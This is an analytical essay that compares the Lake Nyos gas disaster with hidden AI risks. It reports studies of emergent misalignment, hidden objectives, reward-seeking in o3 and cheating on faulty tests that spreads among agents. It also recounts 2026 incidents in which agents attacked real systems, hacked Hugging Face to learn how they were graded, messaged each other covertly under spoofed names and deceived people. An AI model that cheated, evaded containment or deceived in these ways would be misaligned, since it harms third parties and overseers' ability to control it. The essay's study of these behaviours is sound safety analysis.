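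Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that such jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has 20 steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of solving the task is:

P = p²⁰

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
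|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, success on the whole task stays near zero and then rises sharply, even when accuracy on each step rises smoothly. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time would have a 92% chance of solving none of 100 such tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored addition by how close the models came to the right digits, and Quanta Magazine reports that the sudden jump became a gradual improvement.

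A finer score can reveal growth that a coarse one misses. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes methods that do this, including one that can detect very low success rates. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time would solve a 20-step task about once in 1,250 attempts, which somebody could notice by running that many. The gas at Lake Nyos was also hidden but detectable, since one sample of deep water would have revealed it.

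"Mirage" is still a misleading word when success depends on completing the whole task. If a cyberattack needs 20 correct steps, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time is almost useless to an attacker, while one that does so 95% of the time helps a great deal. The formula is only a rough guide, because a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake, and one very hard step can make every attempt fail.

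The scoring method does not explain every sudden jump in performance. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the test error dropped suddenly even though that measure gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, lists other jumps that remain under smooth scoring. In one kind, models that differ only in their random starting point split into two groups. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) offers a sensible rule. If only the test score jumps, the test may be responsible, but if an internal measure changes first, the jump probably reflects a change in the model.

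### Abilities a finished model already has

A model can also have abilities that its users have not yet found a way to bring out. Elicitation means using prompting, tools or extra training to find them.

In a well-known early case, researchers greatly improved a model's results by changing only the prompt. In 2022 Jason Wei and others at Google tested PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, on school mathematics problems. It solved about 18% of them when the prompt contained eight examples with only the answers, and about 57% when the examples also showed the reasoning. Companies have since trained their models to reason this way by default, so that gap has mostly closed.

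Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, compared many ways to improve a trained model, including tools, prompting methods and light extra training. Most raised test scores as much as using five times more computing power in the original training would have, and some matched the effect of using more than twenty times more. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

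Elicitation is therefore a good candidate for a small trigger, because a change that takes little effort can bring out an ability that took much more effort to create. But a better prompt for one task does not produce better prompts for the next. The studies also measure the gap between what a model can do and what it shows at only one moment, so they cannot show whether that gap is growing. When elicitation fails, the model may lack the ability, or the researchers may not have tried the right method.

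Extra training can also help predict the abilities of larger models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes work by Snell and colleagues, who found that training small models further on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. They used that shift to predict when larger models would show the ability without the extra training.

### Tendencies that ordinary tests miss

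A tendency is harder to test for than an ability, because a model can behave well in every test and still behave badly in other circumstances. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

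The same flawed code had no such effect when the user in the examples requested it for a security class. The intent shown in the examples seems to have mattered more than the code. In another version, the model wrote flawed code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. Its wider bad behaviour also appeared only with that phrase, so ordinary tests would have missed it.

The extra training on flawed code was a small change with a wide effect. It may have brought out a pattern of bad behaviour that the original model already contained, or it may have created that pattern, and it is unclear which.

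Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted a tendency in a model to see whether others could find it. They trained the model to seek high scores from the programs that rate answers during training, even where those programs rate answers wrongly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not. The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, but the result fits Lake Nyos, where access to the deep water mattered more than the number of visits to the shore.

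In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar tendency that nobody had planted. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A model may learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so no amount of ordinary testing can tell them apart.

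The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy further on thousands of invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but needed that tool to finish.

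The models were saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, grader believed to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early copy and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, produced similar results. Højmark and colleagues compared four copies on harmless choices of coding style across 14 sets of tasks. The grader's influence grew on average from the early copies to the late ones. The influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, relative to one another, changed much less.

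This is the best evidence so far of a hidden tendency that grows during the training of a large model. The method also passed a check on models with known loyalties, though it did poorly on one model the researchers had trained to please users. The main weakness is that the evidence of growth comes from a single training run. The rise was also small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and most tasks were short. Nothing in the results suggests a threshold, and o3's later safety training may have changed the tendency before release.

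### Cheating that spreads

None of these experiments included a chain reaction, in which each part of a release sets off more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested for one among AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty automatic test that correct code would always fail. Agents were instructed not to write code just to pass the test, and to report a problem they could not solve.

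When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

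An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of the others). The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes (39% compared with 32%).

To see whether cheating could spread by itself, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, or by about 40% a round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time.

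Only six of the 191 agents that were free to choose, about 3%, could see the planted cheat in the first round, so most of the 11% must have started cheating for other reasons. Some may have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after six honest teammates had failed, and none did when the record was empty. Even so, the rise in later rounds and the link between neighbours are good evidence that cheating spread from agent to agent.

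On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Whether cheating broke out therefore depended on the task as well as the trigger, much as a rising plume in a lake dies out if the water around it holds too little gas. Cheating also spread more slowly when the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, reaching 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In a smaller experiment without "accepted" labels, cheating fell from 61 of 80 to 12 with one warning and to 2 with a second.

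Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test that an agent could pass only by cheating. Most of the experiments, including those with networks of agents, used a single OpenAI model. Nothing built up in the agents beforehand, since their weights never changed. They were ready to copy from the start, but testing them one at a time did not reveal this.

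### The five features in these experiments

| Evidence | Growing stock | Concealment | Threshold | Small trigger | Self-feeding release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | yes | yes, from ordinary scores | yes, in small networks | no, training just continues | no, though the build-up can speed itself up |
| Sudden abilities in larger models | yes | only from coarse tests | often just a steep curve | no | no |
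| Elicitation | not measured over time | until somebody finds the right method | no | yes | no |
| Flawed-code training | unclear | yes, in one version | not tested | yes | no |
| Reward-seeking in o3 | yes, in one run | yes, from ordinary tests | none found | a changed belief about the grader | not tested |
| Cheating between agents | no | yes, when agents work alone | none found | yes, one accepted cheat | yes, on one problem |

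Of the parallels with Lake Nyos, gradual build-up and concealment have the best support. A release that feeds itself has the least, and that evidence comes from an experiment in which nothing had built up. No study has yet combined a tendency that grows unseen with a release that spreads. Researchers could test this by running Vaid's networks with copies of a model saved early and late in one training run, to see whether cheating spreads further among the late copies.

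## Records of AI progress and incidents: did a build-up show beforehand?

Companies and outside groups keep records of AI progress, much as researchers surveyed Lake Nyos after 1986. They track computing power, test scores and, since the summer of 2026, a number of serious accidents. We can use these records to ask whether AI abilities grew visibly, and whether anybody could tell beforehand how close a model was to doing harm.

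### Growth in plain view

Computing power is the easiest part of AI progress to track because analysts can count chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. This growth is visible, but chip counts do not measure what the models built with those chips can do.

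The best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred software tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

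p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may still fail at some tasks that a person can do in two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

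The latest version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, came out in January 2026 with more tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 earlier models and found that the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR currently estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95% range: 104 to 158 days), which is about sevenfold growth a year.

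METR's time horizon trend has proved more robust than its estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published under the pseudonym ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

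Epoch AI's index combines many tests into one score. By that measure, frontier models improve each year by about as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI suggests extending this trend for a simple forecast of future abilities.

A forecast that extended either line would have been right about the direction but would have underestimated the speed. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. METR's first estimate, published in March 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. After one year, a forecast at that rate would have been about half the actual figure. By contrast, the gas at Nyos built up at a constant rate for fifteen years.

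### Where the scale ends

METR has also run out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models reliably. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR lists Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours. With a doubling time of 129 days, a model on the trend would pass 16 hours about 54 days later. As of October, according to Metavert, no frontier model newer than Mythos Preview was in the table of horizons.

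METR then tried to set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities with 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reported in June that it could not, because the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR still judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of a little extra evidence from Anthropic, and thought the model probably could not run research projects lasting several weeks without help. In a separate test, agents have to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and METR (2026) reports that they now complete some that would take people weeks.

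Cheating makes results on long tasks harder to interpret. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers threw out at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. The records show steady growth until spring 2026, but evaluators have had to infer much of the growth since then.

### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard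 set-up.

This looks like the sudden release of something hidden, but steady growth could produce the same figures. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 70.3% means odds of about 2.4 to 1, some 234 times higher. If the odds had risen by the same factor every month for eight months, they would have roughly doubled each time:

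| Month | Score if the odds grew steadily |
|---|---|
| March | 1% |
| May | 4% |
| July | 13% |
| September | 38% |
| November | 70% |

Most of the visible rise comes in the second half, although nothing has sped up. These figures are calculated, and the real scores in between may have followed a different path. The figures also start from exactly 1%, while the real models began below that, where the test could hardly distinguish a model close to succeeding from one nowhere near it.

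Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes this as the natural life cycle of a test. A multiple-choice test such as MMLU is informative only in the middle of its range. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, and GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and scores have since risen slowly towards a ceiling of about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

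Other measures gave some warning that AI models would largely solve ARC-AGI-3. On its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later. Anyone who knew the results of earlier tests had good reason to expect the same on the new one within a year or two.

The general trend would have been a poor guide to the date. If METR's horizon kept growing at its recent rate, it roughly quadrupled between March and November. If each doubling of the horizon had also doubled the odds of success on ARC-AGI-3, a score of 1% would have risen to less than 4%. To reach 70%, the odds had to grow about 18-fold with each doubling, and nobody had a rule for converting one measure into the other. General ability was visible, but its effect on a particular task was not, and danger usually depends on particular tasks. In an article for the first anniversary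 of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published under the same title, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" state-level hacking ability in Claude Mythos by March 2026.

### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, looked for precedents in nearly forty historical trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts ten sudden jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per kilogram, and the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858, which cut the time to send a message across the ocean from days to minutes.

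Large jumps therefore happen but are uncommon. They are probably rarer than ten in forty, because Grace and colleagues looked for trends that might contain one. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess programs, the closest of these trends to modern AI, never jumped by as much as ten years of progress at once.

The size of a jump also depended on which quantity the researchers measured. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in explosive power per kilogram but a much smaller one in destruction per dollar, since the first bombs were extremely expensive. ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizon differ in a similar way. A sudden rise in one measure does not mean that everything underlying it rose suddenly, but if that measure is the one that matters for safety, smooth growth in other measures is little reassurance.

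### Overhang and gradual release

Many people in the industry argue that releasing AI systems gradually prevents a sudden jump. Suppose developers stopped training better models for several years while factories went on making chips. The unused computing power would be an overhang, and the first developer to resume training could produce a model far more capable than any the public had seen. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that starting sooner leaves less computing power idle and that frequent releases give people time to adapt.

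The size of such an overhang depends on how long developers wait. If the computing power available for training grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, a three-year pause would allow a training run about 16 times larger. A one-month pause would allow one only about 8% larger. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, but that pause provides little evidence about whether long ones are dangerous.

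Critics reply that releasing models also speeds up the build-up, because sales pay for more chips, rivals learn what is possible, and developers use each model to help build the next. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic, which include its deals for $500 billion of computing power and the fact that Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks there. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls these ordinary business and holds that a company at the frontier is far more effective at raising safety standards across the industry.

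Letting gas out of a lake has no such side effect. At Nyos the stock changes each year by the recharge F minus the amount r that the pipes remove:

change in stock = F − r

The springs supply about 100 million moles a year whether or not the pipes are running. When the first pipe was removing 900 million, the lake lost 800 million a year. For AI, the stock in this argument is the gap between what developers could build and what people are prepared for. Each release closes part of the gap, but it also adds something to the supply. If b is the amount that each unit released adds:

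change in stock = F + b·r − r

With the same figures and b at 0.5, the stock would still shrink by 350 million a year. At b = 1 it would grow by 100 million a year whatever the release rate, and above 1, faster release would make it grow faster. Nobody has measured b for AI, so each side of this dispute could be right about the direction of its own effect, but neither knows which effect is larger.

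The pipes at Nyos also get rid of the gas, which disperses in the air. Releasing an AI ability gradually can make it less surprising, but the ability remains available afterwards, including to people who would misuse it.

### Is there a gas-pressure probe for AI?

A gas-pressure probe shows how close a lake's deep water is to bubbling. The nearest proposal for AI came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training, as a basis for common limits on AI.

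A language model that has read part of a text gives a probability to each possible next fragment of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a perplexity of 2 means the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the models that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.1.

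Under the proposal, each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a set milestone. OpenAI had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, so for years only outsiders lacked the readings. At Lake Nyos, nobody had readings from the bottom of the lake before 1986.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. But Kaplan saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit: it leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing how they train or test, and a cap on the first stage would push companies towards more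 reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from Kaplan's reply that show the first drawback clearly. The index is Anthropic's internal measure of general ability.

| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

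GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third in ability. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Measuring only loss would miss these differences, much as a probe in Lake Nyos that measured carbon dioxide but not methane would have missed some of the gas.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. A regulator who watched only the loss would have thought the build-up had levelled off, while METR's time horizon was growing several-fold each year. Part of the flat stretch may come from the measurement, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments during that time and admits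 that it tested on a small amount of text.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much AI progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models with public weights, Epoch AI's index rose about half as fast at a given perplexity as it did for the leading models overall (95% range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, freezing perplexity would at best halve the speed of progress. This is also good evidence for overhang, since developers kept finding more ability in models that predict text no better than older ones.

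At Nyos, Henry's law gives the saturation threshold before anyone measures the gas in the water. Nobody knows the loss at which anything dangerous begins, so even a perfect measurement of loss would not show how close a model is to that point. The label at 0.76 was added to the chart after models had started solving open problems. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

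OpenAI's proposal still has some value, because even an arbitrary limit gives a company a point where it must stop until it meets a milestone in monitoring. Kaplan also wants several measures side by side, which according to oaoage would cover general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much of that research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. The amount of research AI performs is the most useful of these for the comparison with a lake, because it could reveal a build-up that speeds up as it grows.

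### What outside evaluators found

Anthropic also sets its own early-warning thresholds, including one for models that could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its models of July 2026 carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. The company may therefore have missed an early warning, and METR could say only that the crossing was plausible, even with extensive access to private data. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), the company is now developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

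The public has seen less of the evidence than the evaluators have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

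Abilities are easier to test than intentions. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, adds that the company's best task-based tests of automated research no longer separate one model from the next. The company also found that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

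In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

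Doubt about the test method matters because passing a test is weak evidence of safety if the test misses most dangerous models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that safe models always pass. If the test catches nine out of ten dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches three out of ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 7%. George Kling's 1985 samples from Nyos were a test of the weaker kind because he took them from the surface.

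METR's reason for reassurance will also expire. On this view, the models were safe because their ability was still limited, much as a lake at half saturation is fairly safe, and the evidence suggests that ability is rising steeply. In November METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check, though it still thought the model unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

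Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to pass the tests.

### When models reached the open internet

In the summer of 2026, several companies' models broke into real computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases. Testers had told Claude models that they were working in a simulation and asked them to attack computer systems, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they attacked real ones. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins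 by their own models, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

The configuration error was a small trigger, as falling rocks may have been at Nyos, and it led to an incident only because of tendencies already present in the models. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A more careful model with the same connection would have stopped and reported the problem.

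According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later withdrew from that position. Its September assessment judged the behaviour misaligned. That explanation is better, because an open connection explains how the models could reach real systems but not why they carried on when there were signs that the systems were real.

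This tendency would have been hard to detect with ordinary tests. In a true simulation, a model that attacks its target is doing what the testers asked, so a reckless model and a careful one behave alike until the environment turns out to be real. But there is no sign that the recklessness had been growing. It may have been constant for years while the models got better at breaking into systems, in which case the risk grew through an improvement that everybody could see.

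OpenAI's incidents went further. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts how hundreds of its agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to message each other despite restrictions on doing so. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how some of them imitated the wiki administrator's name by swapping one Latin letter for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. In a third case, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing invented human identities to deceive people.

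Moody and others describe these agents as having evaded the systems meant to contain them, so the trigger here came partly from the models. The messages on the wiki also suggest how a release could spread among agents, as cheating did in Vaid's experiments, but it is unclear whether any agent broke out because of the messages.

The harm was limited. The companies and researchers describe break-ins, a malicious upload and attempts at deception, and nobody died. In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by Claude on real websites, called their impact minimal, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These events involved a small trigger and an existing tendency, but showed at most weak signs of a self-sustaining release.

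The incidents may have been more useful as warnings, like the fish kills at Lake Hule. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic later reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. Unlike a lake, which has less gas left after a release, a model that breaks into a company's systems is unchanged until its developers retrain it.

A warning also has to reach other people in time. Yudkowsky and colleagues date the first escapes within OpenAI to May, the large waves of online activity to June and the break-ins to July, and say the company did not begin to explain them until the end of July. According to Moody, OpenAI had known about the agents on the wiki for many months before the public heard of them in September. During that time, other developers were running similar tests without knowing what had gone wrong in OpenAI's.

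## Old flaws in software and cryptography that AI is now finding

Old flaws in ordinary software and cryptography are the AI-related danger most like the gas in Lake Nyos. Programmers leave mistakes in their code, and some of these let an intruder crash a machine or take it over. Mathematicians can also overlook a weakness in an encryption method. Either kind of flaw can go unnoticed for decades while more people come to rely on the software or the method. AI is the trigger in this comparison because it makes such flaws much easier to find.

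Programmers can correct a mistake in code with a patch, but if the mathematics of a cipher is weak, everyone who uses it has to switch to another one.

### Bugs that people had missed for decades

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. More than 99% of them were still unfixed at that point, so the company described only a few in detail.

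| Software | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | crash a machine from a distance |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | take full control of some servers |
| FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video | 16 years | probably little, because the flaw is hard to exploit |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published that July, adds that the model could find and exploit flaws by itself across a very wide range of software. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

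These flaws were better hidden than the gas in Lake Nyos, because people had searched this code and missed them, whereas nobody had sampled the lake's deep water before 1986. Anyone can read the code of all three programs, and OpenBSD's developers are known for checking theirs line by line. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw. However, Anthropic picked these examples, so they are little evidence of how old a typical flaw is.

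Google said in late 2024 that an AI-assisted tool had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, and that the flaw had probably been there for two decades. In a contest that the American defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, AI systems searched real programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The systems found 54 of these and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The organisers could count how many planted flaws the systems missed, but in ordinary software nobody knows how many flaws a search has missed.

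Some old weaknesses persist because their owners have not paid to remove them. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations with longstanding weaknesses for AI to uncover.

### The factoring records of September 2026

RSA, one of the two main methods of encryption on today's web, relies on a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can work out the primes can read the messages. How hard the primes are to find depends on the number's length in bits.

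The public record for factoring an RSA number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, credits Claude with helping. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that the calculation ran on idle graphics chips.

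Reports differ on whether AI helped with the earlier record. Scientific American says Lu seemingly used no AI, but notes conflicting reports about Cognition's agent, Devin. The Slovak-language report by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, gives AI agents part of the credit, as does Ivezic. Anyone can easily check the factorization by multiplying the two primes.

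For the best published method on ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly as:

work ≈ exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

Cryptographers often convert this into a security level, where n bits means that an attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook gives the 862-bit number a security level of 74 bits. The same conversion gives the other figures in this table.

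| Length of number | Security level | Work compared with 896 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 72 | 0.15 |
| 862 bits | 74 | 0.4 |
| 896 bits | 75 | 1 |
| 1,024 bits | 80 | 30 |
| 2,048 bits | 110 | 35 billion |

Anyone who can pay for about thirty times as much computation as Weis used could therefore break 1,024-bit keys, which some older systems still use. Weis thinks many organisations with data centres full of graphics chips could do it. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November DeepMind's agents and a group of cryptographers found two ways to lower the cost further. Kovacs and Ivezic both regard 2,048-bit keys as still safe from ordinary computers.

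Factoring records show publicly how close a given key length is to being broken, somewhat as gas measurements show how close a lake is to saturation. Owners of 1,024-bit keys have had years of notice. But the formula covers only published methods. A better method could make the gap in difficulty between 896 and 2,048 bits much smaller than the table suggests, and earlier factoring records would not have revealed this.

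### The weaknesses announced in December

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a discovery of that more worrying kind. Each company, while testing models it had not yet released, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet users rely on. According to the statement, these flaws "have always existed". The companies have not named the algorithms or disclosed their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the public faced no immediate threat.

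They had already told the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, told operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

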